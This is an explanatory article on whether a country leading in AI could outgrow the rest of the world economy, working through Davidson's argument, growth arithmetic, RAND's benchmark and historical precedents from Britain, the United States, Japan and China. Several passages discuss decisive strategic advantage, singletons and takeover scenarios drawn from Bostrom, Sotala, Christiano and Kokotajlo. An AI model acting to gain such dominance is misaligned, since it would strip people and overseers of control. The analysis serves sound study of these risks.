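# Could a Leader in AI Outgrow the Rest of the World Economy?

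## What does it mean to outgrow the world economy?

A country outgrows the world economy when it grows faster than everyone else for long enough to produce more than half, and eventually nearly all, of the world's output. If a country that produces as much as all others combined doubles in size relative to them, it produces two thirds of the total, and after ten such doublings it produces 99.9 percent. The other countries' share shrinks even if none of them gets poorer and the leading country never invades or robs anyone.

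The possibility has attracted attention because some researchers expect artificial intelligence to make economies grow many times faster than they do now, and to do so in one place before others. Tom Davidson set out the argument at length in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

### Output, and growth that speeds up

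A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services it produces in a year. Gross world product is the sum of every country's GDP, and an actor's output share is its part of that sum. The United States, with a GDP of about $31 trillion in 2025, has roughly a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates. Adjusting for price differences between countries (a haircut costs less in Chengdu than in Chicago) lowers the American share to about 15 percent, below China's.

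Neither number is quite the right measure here, because GDP includes services such as haircuts that don't help build robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, debated the essay with Davidson in a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, where he measured output by how useful it is for further growth. By that measure, a leader could account for most of the world's output while its share of ordinary GDP was still modest.

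Economies in recent history have grown roughly exponentially, or by a steady percentage each year. Davidson estimates that countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If all economies grow at the same rate, none outgrows the others. For example, if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 2.5 percent a year, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

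In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. In this equation, the growth rate always equals k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster in percentage terms as well as in dollars.

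Suppose two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, and k is 0.025. The larger initially grows at 5 percent a year and the smaller at 2.5 percent. After 10 years their sizes are 4 and 1.33, and the larger economy's share of their combined output has risen from 67 to 75 percent. After 15 years the sizes are 8 and 1.6. After 19 years they are 40 and 1.9, and the larger economy's share is 95 percent. In year 20 its size in the formula becomes infinite, which is impossible, so some physical limit has to slow its growth before then. The argument requires only that the acceleration last long enough. Davidson thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years, and finds it plausible that at the limits of technology both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks.

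Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the reason to expect that a leader in AI could outgrow the rest of the world economy. Today, extra output can be invested in more machines, but it doesn't quickly lead to more workers. If AI and robots can do the work of people, then investing output in chips and robots adds labour, which produces more output to invest.

Definitions of AGI differ on how much human work it can do, which determines whether it would close this loop. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, gives the general definition as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A system could meet either definition and still need people for physical work such as bricklaying.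 The loop closes only if machines do that work too, so AGI here has to mean AI that can do essentially all the work people can do. Even with such AI, as Davidson acknowledges, most economists do not expect growth to accelerate significantly.

### Dominance without a war

A country that produced nearly everything would have power as well as wealth. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), separates whether a project would gain such a lead from whether it would use the lead to create a "singleton". Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines that term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent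 any threat to its own supremacy.

People usually think of the advantage in terms of force. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Kaj Sotala looked for the abilities an AI would need, starting from the assumption that some offensive capability must overcome humanity's defences. Davidson treats growth as a separate route because it requires no such capability. Building factories quickly also breaks no international norm. Davidson deliberately leaves out whether other countries would stand by, and asks whether the economics would work if nobody intervened by force.

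Davidson concludes that the country leading in AI, either the United States or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a hard, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Otherwise, its companies would compete to sell AI and robots abroad, and the buyers would learn to copy them. Davidson thinks the effort would most likely come from the United States and its allies, who might extend current export controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also attempt it.

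The essay argues that an economy could go on to make nearly all of the world's output if it already makes more than half, accepts slower growth for a while, acts as one and keeps its inventions to itself. Any of these conditions could fail, and no large market economy does either of the last two today. Davidson does not forecast this outcome. He calls the essay speculative and its conclusions "lightly held", and he ends up "pretty unsure" whether the spread of technology would keep an American or American-led economy below 90 percent of world output.

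The essay also argues that resources nobody yet owns could make an existing lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so an economy that could harvest the rest would have enormous room to grow. Without such resources, a leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and the others would eventually catch up. Davidson does not assume that new resources would make anyone dominant in the first place, because a country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of them.

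### Where the idea came from

In *Dreams of Autarky*, an early discussion of the idea, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) used "local singularity" for the vision of a small country or large corporation whose technology improves so fast that it grows big enough to take over everything. He doubted this would happen, arguing that the parts of the world economy grow together, each relying on advances made elsewhere.

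Bostrom's book added a reason why a small lead might grow. As Grace summarises it, if AI progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. In a guest section of the same summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a small group with better technology still tends to do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

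*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that such an advantage did not require a sudden jump, because in a world moving ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of three years or less could be worth what thirty years used to be. Kokotajlo later wrote that this argument "made a big mistake". Davidson's August 2025 essay shifted the question from AI projects to whole economies and their growth rates. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a mathematical model of a leading and a following bloc to find when the gap between them closes and when it widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

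Since Christiano's reply, the actor in these accounts has changed from a small team to a country, which needs far less relative growth. A team that spends a billion dollars a year must multiply its output many thousands of times to make up a noticeable share of the world economy. A country with a quarter of world output matches everyone else combined once its output has tripled relative to theirs. That is still a lot of growth, but it makes the economic version of the idea much less exotic than a single laboratory taking over the world.

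### Countries, blocs and companies

A country has a government that can tax, forbid exports and stop its own regions from breaking away. Its companies have competing interests, and many of their best customers are foreign. How large the country must be at the start is disputed. In the LessWrong exchange, Kokotajlo argued that even Israel might outgrow the world with a six-month lead in a very fast intelligence explosion (a period in which AI improves AI), if nobody attacked or embargoed it. Davidson agreed that the United States could plausibly do it in such a scenario, but thought this "less certain and more complicated" than Kokotajlo did.

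The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, by Davidson's count, so as a bloc they would start with the majority that a single country would first have to reach. But some members might later leave the others behind, just as the bloc had left outsiders behind. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them can band together and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this might prefer that nobody start. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could still hold a bloc together, and that a single country largely avoids the problem because its government can stop a group from breaking away.

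A company is easier to coordinate than a country or an alliance, but it starts with far less output. GDP is also counted in the country where production happens, not where the owner is based. Davidson pointed out in the same exchange that if an American company's robots build machines in Germany, the value they add is German GDP, and the German government can tax it. One company could therefore own most of the world's production, spread across dozens of countries, without any of those countries outgrowing the rest of the world. Davidson rates this outcome as less likely than a country outgrowing the world, but "strikingly plausible".

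One actor could come to hold most of the world's research capacity before it produces most of the world's output. Research capacity is the amount of effective research work an actor can do with people and with AI running on its chips. In Davidson's scenario for a company, one firm automates its own AI research before anyone else, pulls ahead on algorithms, and uses that lead to attract investment and buy the vast majority of the world's AI chips. It then controls close to 100 percent of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. It may still own hardly any factories, because machines, power plants, vehicles and the know-how to make them are spread across the world, and physical plant is much harder to copy than software.

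Christiano had raised a similar possibility in 2014, in a comment under Grace's summary. If AI research quickly went from being a small part of the economy to the most important part, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could have 90 percent after everyone revalued those resources. Christiano thought this was not too likely, because it would take an abrupt change that the rest of the world had failed to anticipate.

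The leader in AI could do most of the world's research for some time while producing well under half of the world's goods. Davidson expects that, by default, American AI systems would direct German workers in German factories, and that most manufacturing would take place outside the United States even if the United States had a big lead in AGI. To outgrow the world, the leader would have to turn its research into factories and robots of its own before its rivals' AI caught up.

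## How much faster would the leader have to grow, and for how long?

The answer depends partly on the leader's share of world output today. Economists measure that share either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries.

### Today's output shares

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world to produce just over $128 trillion at market prices in 2026, including $32.64 trillion in the United States and $21.55 trillion in China. These are its October forecasts, as mapped in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). In 2025, the European Union produced $21.24 trillion and the whole world $118.35 trillion, according to World Bank data in Trading Economics' *European Union* and FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, respectively.

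China has the largest share of world output at purchasing power parity. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts it at 19.6 percent in 2025, compared with 14.6 percent for the United States. The IMF projections in Statistics Times (2026) imply about 14 percent for the EU.

| | Share at market prices | Share at PPP | Growth relative to everyone else needed to reach half, market prices | The same, PPP |
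|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5% | 14.6% | 2.9-fold | 5.8-fold |
| China | 16.8% | 19.6% | 4.9-fold | 4.1-fold |
| European Union | 18% | 14% | 4.6-fold | 6.3-fold |

Switching from market prices to PPP doubles the growth the United States needs and slightly reduces what China needs. Market prices better measure what a country can import, because it pays world prices for foreign chips and machine tools, while PPP better measures what it can build at home with its own workers and materials. A leader in AI would need to do both, so neither column is enough on its own.

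The choice of measure matters even more for an American-led bloc. In the Forethought essay, Davidson adds up the market-price shares of world output for the United States (25 percent), the EU (15), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5), which come to just over half. At PPP, the 43 countries that the IMF classes as advanced economies together produce 39.4 percent of world output. That list includes South Korea and Taiwan but leaves out a few EU members, such as Poland. By this measure, the bloc still has to grow about 1.5-fold relative to everyone else to reach a majority.

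### A steady growth gap

Let L be the leader's output and W the output of the rest of the world. If they grow at steady, continuously compounded rates g_L and g_W, the ratio between them after t years is

L(t) / W(t) = (L₀ / W₀) × e^((g_L − g_W) × t)

Only the difference between the two rates matters. A leader that grows at 12 percent while everyone else grows at 2 percent gains on them exactly as fast as one that grows at 40 percent while they grow at 30. Solving for time gives

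years needed = ln(required ratio / starting ratio) / growth gap

If the leader's share of world output is s, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's is s / (1 − s). A leader with 25 percent of world output starts at a ratio of 1 to 3. The ratio is 1 when the leader has half of world output, 9 when it has 90 percent, and 99 when it has 99 percent, so reaching those shares requires the ratio to rise 3-fold, 27-fold and 297-fold, respectively.

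| Growth gap (points a year, continuous) | Years from 25% to 50% | Years from 25% to 90% | Years from 25% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 66 | 114 |
| 10 | 11 | 33 | 57 |
| 23 | 4.8 | 14 | 25 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

Continuous rates treat growth as compounding at every instant. They are close to ordinary annual rates when growth is slow, but well below them when it is fast. If the leader's continuous growth rate is 5 percentage points higher than the others', its output relative to theirs rises 5.1 percent in a year. With a gap of 23 points it rises 26 percent, and with a gap of 100 points it rises 172 percent.

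For a leader that starts with a quarter of world output, reaching 90 percent takes three times as long as reaching half, because its output relative to the rest of the world's must grow 27-fold rather than 3-fold, and 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. The leader's share, s, rises at a yearly rate of the growth gap times s × (1 − s), so it rises fastest when the leader has half of world output. With a 10-point gap, the leader gains about 1.9 percentage points of world output a year when it has a quarter, 2.5 when it has half, and 0.9 when it has 90 percent.

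The growth gap can vary from year to year, because the leader's share of world output depends on the sum of the yearly gaps. This sum can be measured in point-years, where one point-year is a one-percentage-point gap lasting one year. Starting from a quarter of world output, the leader needs about 110 point-years to reach half, such as 11 years at 10 points or 5 years at 22. It needs 330 to reach 90 percent and 569 to reach 99 percent. Any year in which the rest of the world grows faster subtracts from the total.

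The United States is currently growing more slowly than the rest of the world. The IMF forecasts growth of 2.3 percent for the United States and 3.1 percent for the world in 2026 (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, Associated Press, 2026). The IMF weights countries by PPP when it averages their growth, so these forecasts imply about 3.2 percent for the world outside the United States and a growth gap of roughly minus 0.9 percentage points. If that gap persisted, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would halve in about 76 years.

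These are real growth rates, which exclude price changes. World output in current dollars rose 6 percent in 2025, according to FRED, while real growth was 3.5 percent. A country's share of world output at market prices can also jump because its currency strengthens, even if it produces no more than before.

If the output of all other countries stayed at its 2026 level of about $95 trillion, the United States would have to produce about $860 trillion a year to account for 90 percent of world output. That is nearly seven times what the whole world produces now. To reach 99 percent, it would have to produce about $9,400 trillion a year, more than 70 times current world output. If other countries keep growing, the United States would have to produce even more.

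### RAND's benchmark

The 23-point row in the table corresponds to a threshold in RAND's model of a leading and a following bloc. Sytsma singles out simulated runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the ratio has to grow by a factor of about 1.26 every year, since 1.26^20 is roughly 100. Sytsma describes this as a growth difference of about 26 percentage points a year. With continuous compounding, the difference is ln(100) / 20, or about 23 points.

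Sytsma notes that this is slightly below the 30 percent annual growth that researchers often use to define "explosive" growth. But if the follower grows at 3 percent a year, a leader that gains 26 percent on it annually has to grow at almost exactly 30 percent, so the two benchmarks are nearly the same.

One reason for choosing an income ratio of 100 is that if each bloc put a tenth of its income into AI hardware, the leader's annual spending on hardware would be ten times the follower's entire annual income.

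As Sytsma says, the exact cutoff makes little difference, because the extra growth the leader needs depends on the logarithm of the gap. For an 80-fold gap in 20 years, the leader must grow 22 percentage points a year faster, continuously compounded, and for a 120-fold gap, 24 points.

The benchmark needs two adjustments before it can be applied to a real country. Sytsma's blocs start out equal, but a country with a quarter of world output would need almost five extra years at the same growth gap to match the output of the rest of the world. The model also compares income per person, not total output. If the leader had a quarter of the follower's population, a 100-fold gap in income per person would be a 25-fold gap in total output, and the leader would have 96 percent of the total instead of 99.

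### Growth that feeds on size

None of this explains why a 23-point gap would open or last for decades. In Davidson's basic argument, the gap comes from size.

Davidson's hyperbolic equation makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

The growth rate is output multiplied by the constant k. If output is measured in trillions of dollars and k is 0.001, a $30 trillion economy grows at 3 percent a year. The growth rate in year zero is therefore kY₀, where Y₀ is starting output.

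All the acceleration comes from the denominator, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a constant amount, kY₀, every year. Output doubles each time the denominator halves, and each halving takes half as long as the one before. At a starting growth rate of 3 percent, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2. After 33.3 years the denominator reaches zero and the formula is undefined.

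A larger economy has a larger kY₀, so its denominator shrinks faster. Here are two economies that start at sizes 1.5 and 1, with k at 0.02:

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3% | 1 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.3% | 1.25 | 2.5% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 3.75 | 7.5% | 1.67 | 3.3% | 2.25 |
| 30 | 15 | 30% | 2.5 | 5% | 6 |
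| 33 | 150 | 300% | 2.9 | 5.9% | 51 |

The gap in growth rates widens slowly for two decades, from one percentage point at the start to about four in year 20. Nearly all of the divergence comes in the last few years, when the larger economy is close to the end of its growth curve and the smaller one is not.

The equation also works against a leader that starts small. Suppose the United States has 25 percent of world output, and the other 75 percent trades so freely that it grows as a single economy. If the United States starts at 2 percent growth, the same value of k gives the others 6 percent. After 15 years the American share has fallen to less than 5 percent. A low starting share only delays a leader that has a steady growth advantage, but under hyperbolic growth it can make the leader fall further behind, which is why Davidson's argument needs a country or bloc to pass half of world output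 first.

It also makes the result depend on whether output is measured at market prices or PPP. At market prices, the American economy is 1.5 times the size of China's, the same ratio as in the table. At PPP, China's economy is 1.3 times the size of America's. Under the same equation, the United States therefore leaves China behind if we use market prices, and the reverse happens if we use PPP. Total output is a crude stand-in for whatever would drive the acceleration, because a country can have a large economy by having many people, without being any closer to automating their work.

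### What a lead in time is worth

A lead measured in time avoids some of this trouble. In the table, the smaller economy takes 16.7 years to reach 1.5, the size at which the larger one began. From then on it follows the same path, 16.7 years behind. The ratio between them at any moment is therefore the factor by which the larger economy has grown over the previous 16.7 years.

This holds for any growth path, hyperbolic or not, provided that the follower retraces the leader's steps and the time lead stays constant (copying could shorten it). The leader's size relative to the follower is 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into the time lead:

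size ratio = 2^(time lead / doubling time)

In Davidson's example, one economy is 50 percent larger than another. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, the smaller one needs 14 years to reach the larger one's current size. Output doubles every 23 years at that rate, so 14 years of growth is only 0.6 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.5. If growth accelerates until output doubles every two years, and the leader is still 14 years ahead, its lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times larger and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

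But the fast growth has to last as long as the lead does. Davidson's factor of 128 requires seven doublings in 14 years, and an economy that has only just begun to double every two years hasn't had time for them. In year 30 of the table above, the larger economy is less than two years from its next doubling. If it had doubled that quickly throughout its 16.7-year lead, it would be about 1,000 times the size of the smaller one. It is actually 6 times the size, because it grew much more slowly for most of those years.

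A lead in AI might be much shorter than 14 years, and the leader's output would then have to double much faster to reach the same ratio. The next table shows the leader's size relative to an otherwise identical follower at the end of the lead, if the leader sustains each doubling time throughout.

| Time lead | Doubling every year | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
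| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 2 years | 4 | 16 | 256 | 17 million |

A six-month lead thus makes the leader's output 1.4 times the follower's if output doubles every year, and 64 times if it doubles every month. People who agree about the length of the lead can therefore expect very different consequences if they assume different doubling times. Whether an economy could ever double in a month is disputed.

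For a real country, the follower is the rest of the world, which starts out larger. If a leader has a quarter of world output and everyone else follows the same path six months behind, the ratio of its output to the rest is one third of the figure in the table. With yearly doublings, its share rises only from 25 to 32 percent. To reach half of world output, it would have to double every 3.8 months. Reaching 90 percent would take a doubling time of about five and a half weeks, and 99 percent about three weeks. A leader that started from the American share at PPP would need to double about every ten weeks just to reach half.

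In Kokotajlo's 2019 comparison, a lead of three years or less becomes worth what thirty years used to be. Thirty years of growth at 3 percent multiplies output by 2.4, which by the same calculation would raise a country's share of world output from a quarter to about 45 percent, still short of a majority. A thirty-year lead might matter far more in weapons than in output, but a leader that relies on growth alone needs either a longer lead or a greater acceleration.

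The time lead also determines how long the advantage would last after the leader stopped growing. A country with a six-month lead and an economy that doubled every month would have a 64-fold advantage. If it then reached the limits of technology and stopped growing, while the others kept to the same path, they would catch up in six months.

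## Has any country outgrown the rest of the world before?

No country has produced half of the world's output at any date for which economic historians have attempted an estimate. The usual starting point is the work of Angus Maddison, who reconstructed the GDP of countries that kept no national accounts. The highest shares in his *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* are about a third, for India in the year 0 and China in 1820. Both economies were large because so many people lived there.

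Since then Britain, the United States and China have each gained on everyone else for decades by growing faster. Maddison's totals, which measure output at purchasing power parity, imply these growth gaps, with Japan added for comparison:

| | Period | Share of world output at start | At end | Average growth gap (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1700–1820 | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.5 |
| Britain | 1820–1870 | 5.2% | 9.1% | 1.2 |
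| United States | 1820–1870 | 1.8% | 8.9% | 3.3 |
| United States | 1870–1913 | 8.9% | 19.1% | 2.0 |
| United States | 1913–1950 | 19.1% | 27.3% | 1.2 |
| Japan | 1950–1973 | 3.0% | 7.7% | 4.3 |
| China | 1973–1998 | 4.6% | 11.5% | 4.0 |

The widest of these gaps is less than a fifth of the 23 points in RAND's benchmark.

### Britain

Britain grew fastest relative to the rest of the world between 1820 and 1870, when its economy grew about 2 percent a year, compared with about 0.8 percent elsewhere. Its share of world output then fell to 8.3 percent in 1913 and 6.5 percent in 1950.

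Britain, remembered as the workshop of the world, had a much larger share of world manufacturing than of total output. The historian Paul Bairoch's estimates, in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, put its share of manufacturing at 1.9 percent in 1750, 19.9 percent in 1860 and 22.9 percent in 1880. The lecture slides *World Capitalism* give Britain 32 percent of industrial production in 1870 and 14 percent just before the First World War. The two series have different peaks, but in both, Britain's share of industry was at least twice its share of total output.

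Britain's share of world trade was larger still. The economist Richard Baldwin, in The Wire's *Who Was Most Dominant in World Trade*, puts it at 48 percent in 1808, when Britain produced around 5 percent of world output. The share was that high partly because Britain and Napoleon were blockading each other and suppressing everyone else's commerce. By 1840 it had fallen to 20 percent.

A country can dominate a leading sector and still produce a small share of the world's output, because most of the economy lies outside that sector. In the early nineteenth century most people everywhere grew food, so a country could spin a large part of the world's machine-made yarn without producing much of its grain. A country could likewise lead in AI chips or robot factories without producing much of the world's other goods and services.

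Britain's economic growth slowed after 1870 while other economies sped up. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, British GDP per head had grown 2 percent a year for two decades, but it grew little more than 1 percent a year from 1873 to 1899 and 0.84 percent a year from then until 1914. American industry was already 50 percent more productive per worker than British industry in 1870. Britain also missed much of the next wave of technology. *Slouching Towards Utopia?* recounts that the German firm Siemens built England's first public power station in 1881, and that Germany's electrical industry was more than twice the size of Britain's by the eve of the First World War.

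Kokotajlo recalls that England passed laws against exporting its early industrial technology, but that spies and entrepreneurs got the blueprints and expertise out anyway. He finds this unsurprising because he thinks whole economies leak far more than a single AI project would.

### Davidson's eightfold comparison

Davidson uses Britain to argue that the leader in AI could plausibly pass half of world output. In the Forethought essay, Britain's share of world GDP rises from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. The United States now produces about one dollar for every three produced elsewhere. If its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce eight dollars for every three, or just under 73 percent of the total (Davidson gives 72). China, which starts at one to four, would reach two thirds with the same relative growth.

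The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the dates. Britain's output relative to the rest of the world's grew 2.6-fold between 1500 and 1700, before Britain had any cotton mills, and only 3.4-fold between 1700 and 1870, a period that includes the whole Industrial Revolution. The comparison also applies a multiple from PPP data to the American share at market prices, which is well above the American share at PPP.

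| Precedent | Growth relative to everyone else | US share if repeated, from 25% | From 14.6% (PPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1500–1900 (Davidson) | 8-fold | 73% | 58% |
| Britain, 1700–1870 | 3.4-fold | 53% | 37% |
| Britain, 1820–1870 | 1.8-fold | 38% | 24% |
| United States, 1820–1950 | 20-fold | 87% | 78% |

So the Industrial Revolution proper would take the United States just past half on one measure and leave it well short on the other.

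The figure for 1500 is also uncertain. *Methodology for NAID AI Agent*, the UCLA NAID Center's guide to building output shares from Maddison's data, warns against using the early shares for precise comparison. It cites Maddison's remark that only 6 to 14 countries are directly observed before 1820. Broadberry describes much of the material before 1870 as "guesstimation" in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*. If Britain produced 1.5 percent of world output in 1500, the eightfold rise becomes a little over fivefold.

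The growth was also slow. An eightfold relative increase over 400 years is a growth gap of about half a percentage point a year. At that pace, the United States would need about two centuries to go from a quarter of world output to half. Davidson would presumably reply that AI compresses the process, which is a fair point. If the 170 years after 1700 had happened in 17, Britain's average gap of 0.7 points would have been 7. But the leaks and the copying also took decades, so the comparison only favors the leader if its growth speeds up more than its rivals' imitation does.

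Davidson's 8 percent counts only Britain's own output. The British Empire as a whole produced 23.8 percent of world GDP in 1845, according to Bursa's *How Economic Powers Have Changed in 200 Years*, and India was its most important economic possession. Conquest therefore brought far more of the world's output under British rule than growth at home did. Outgrowing the world is supposed to need no conquest, so the 23.8 percent is not a precedent for it. Even the 8 percent includes whatever British industry gained from colonial markets and materials.

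Finally, Britain started with a tiny share of world output. Even at Britain's peak in 1870, the rest of the world produced ten times as much, so Britain had plenty of foreign customers and suppliers to support its growth. An American economy with 73 percent of world output would face a rest of the world three eighths its size. Because Britain's share never exceeded a tenth, its experience provides little evidence about growth from a quarter of the world economy to three quarters.

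### China in 1820

The hyperbolic equation in Davidson's basic argument implies that the biggest economy grows fastest and leaves the others behind. In 1820 the biggest economy was China's, which produced 33 percent of world output by Maddison's estimate, more than six times as much as Britain. By Bairoch's figures, China also had a third of the world's manufacturing in 1800, nearly all of it handicraft.

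China's output fell by a sixth over the next fifty years, while Britain's nearly tripled. By 1950 China produced 4.5 percent of world output, less than Britain, though it had many times Britain's population.

China fell behind Britain in industrial output per person. Bairoch's index of industrialization per head, reprinted in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, sets Britain in 1900 at 100. Britain stood at 10 in 1750 and China at 8. By 1860 Britain had reached 64 and China had dropped to 4. Baldwin attributes China's and India's earlier size to their having much of the world's best cropland and the people who lived off it. He attributes China's small part in nineteenth-century trade to a long-standing preference for self-sufficiency combined with British gunboat diplomacy.

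The equation describes an economy after AGI, when output can buy labour, so it shouldn't be expected to fit 1820. The case still matters for judging who would lead, because after 1820 almost all of the growth advantage went to countries with advanced production, however small their populations. A large economy that automated late might benefit as little from its size as China did.

### The United States, 1870 to 1950

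The American rise was larger and much quicker than the British one. Between 1820 and 1950, American output grew 20-fold relative to the rest of the world's. If Davidson wanted a dramatic precedent, the United States would be a better one than Britain.

Much of America's rise in the 19th century came from adding people and land. On Bairoch's index, American industrialization per head rose from 9 in 1800 to 69 in 1900, a little under eightfold. Over the same century, the American share of world manufacturing rose nearly 30-fold, from 0.8 to 23.6 percent. Population growth accounts for most of the difference. The OECD's *The World Economy*, a summary of Maddison's work, lists the conquest or settlement of relatively empty, fertile land among the main sources of economic growth over the past millennium.

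The United States did not grow its way to the top by technology alone, as a sceptic can point out. But AGI would matter to growth because it adds labour, and American history suggests that a country gains on the world if it can add workers much faster than others and has resources for them to work with. The United States gained at 3.3 points a year while it was still small and filling up with people.

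By the 1920s the United States made most of the world's machinery. The League of Nations estimated in 1927 that the American share had risen from 50 percent in 1913 to 57.6 percent in 1925. Economies use machines to make more machines, so this is about as close as any country has come to holding most of the world's means of industrial growth. Even so, the American share of world GDP peaked at only 29.7 percent, in 1944, by the figures in Bursa.

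The peak was partly due to disasters in other countries. Germany's output in 1950 was only 12 percent above its 1913 level, and China's was slightly below its 1913 level. American growth had also slowed between those dates, from 3.9 percent a year to 2.8 percent.

After 1950, American growth recovered to 3.9 percent a year, the same rate as from 1870 to 1913. The American share of world output still fell, to 22 percent by 1973, because growth in the rest of the world had risen to 5.1 percent a year. If the United States had kept its average growth lead over the rest of the world from 1870 to 1950, it would have reached half of world output around 2008.

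### China's factories since 1980

China's recovery began with the market reforms of the late 1970s. Maddison estimates that its share of world output rose from 4.6 percent in 1973 to 11.5 percent in 1998, and the IMF now puts it at nearly a fifth.

China's rise in manufacturing was faster. It made under 9 percent of the world's manufacturing output in 2004 and 28 percent in 2023, according to *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. China's output therefore grew an average of at least 7 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's for 19 years, though a stronger yuan accounts for some of the gap. No other large country has had a comparable rise in manufacturing. Baldwin, in *China is the world's sole manufacturing superpower*, notes that the United States took most of a century to overtake Britain,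 while China overtook the United States in 15 or 20 years. China passed Germany in 1998, Japan in 2005 and the United States in 2008.

Baldwin puts China's share of world manufacturing at 35 percent in 2020, but that figure is for gross production, which counts a component when it is sold and again as part of the phone it goes into. This raises China's share because China specialises in sectors, such as electronics, that buy a lot of components. The 28 percent figure measures value added, which excludes purchased inputs and is therefore the right measure to compare with GDP.

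At a steady 7-point growth gap, China would make half of the world's manufactured goods by the mid-2030s, but the gap has probably narrowed already. *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?* (Baldwin, 2025) finds that China's rise levelled off after about 2015 and that its share of world production fell by almost one percentage point between 2020 and 2022. World Bank data reported in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026) still put its share of manufacturing value added at roughly 28 percent. Chinese officials say the country supplied over 30 percent of the world's manufacturing growth from 2021 to 2025, according to *China drives over 30 pct of global manufacturing growth during 2021-2025* (Xinhua, 2025). A country with a 28 percent share has to supply 28 percent of the growth to keep that share, so the officials' figure does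 not imply rapid gains.

Several things have slowed China's growth. Domestic demand is weak after a long housing slump, and the United States and the EU have put tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Chinese manufacturers also have less left to copy. According to CSIS, they absorbed technology and know-how from foreign firms, but in some industries they have now caught up with or passed those firms and must rely more on their own research.

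### The fastest growers were catching up

Japan followed the same course earlier. Between 1950 and 1973 it grew 4.3 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, and over the next 25 years it grew at almost exactly the same rate. South Korea started later, but a chart in the Forethought essay shows that by 2022 its income per head was level with Japan's and more than twice China's.

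These countries could grow so quickly because the techniques they needed already existed elsewhere. They acquired them by buying machines, licensing designs, learning from foreign partners and copying. Baldwin argues that from around 1990, cheaper communication let firms in rich countries combine their know-how with low-wage labour abroad, above all in China. These firms often transferred the technology themselves because it was profitable.

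This pattern extended beyond a few East Asian successes. Bénétrix found that less industrialized countries tended to increase manufacturing per head faster between 1920 and 1990. The tendency was strongest from 1950 to 1973, which was also when the American share fell most.

Countries that are catching up with the leader tend to slow down before they draw level. Broadberry reports a finding by the economist Barry Eichengreen and colleagues that growth has typically slowed when a country's income per head reached 58 percent of the leader's. A leader can therefore stay richer per person for a very long time, as the United States has. But a follower with four times the leader's population needs only a quarter of the leader's income per head to match its total output, and it would normally reach that level long before its growth slowed.

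The widest growth gaps in this record belonged to countries that could copy more advanced ones, whereas a leader in AI would have nobody ahead to copy. Japan and China outgrew the rest of the world by four points a year while they were behind the technological frontier, and the American gap of 3.3 points dates from before 1870, when the United States was still borrowing British methods. Once Britain and the United States were at the frontier, their gaps were one or two points. Those leads lasted for generations, but none produced a majority of world output, and each shrank as other countries adopted the leader's technology. To go from a quarter of world output to half within ten years, a country would need a gap of 11 points, two and a half times what Japan managed while learning from American industry.

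## Could AI speed up growth as much as the argument needs?

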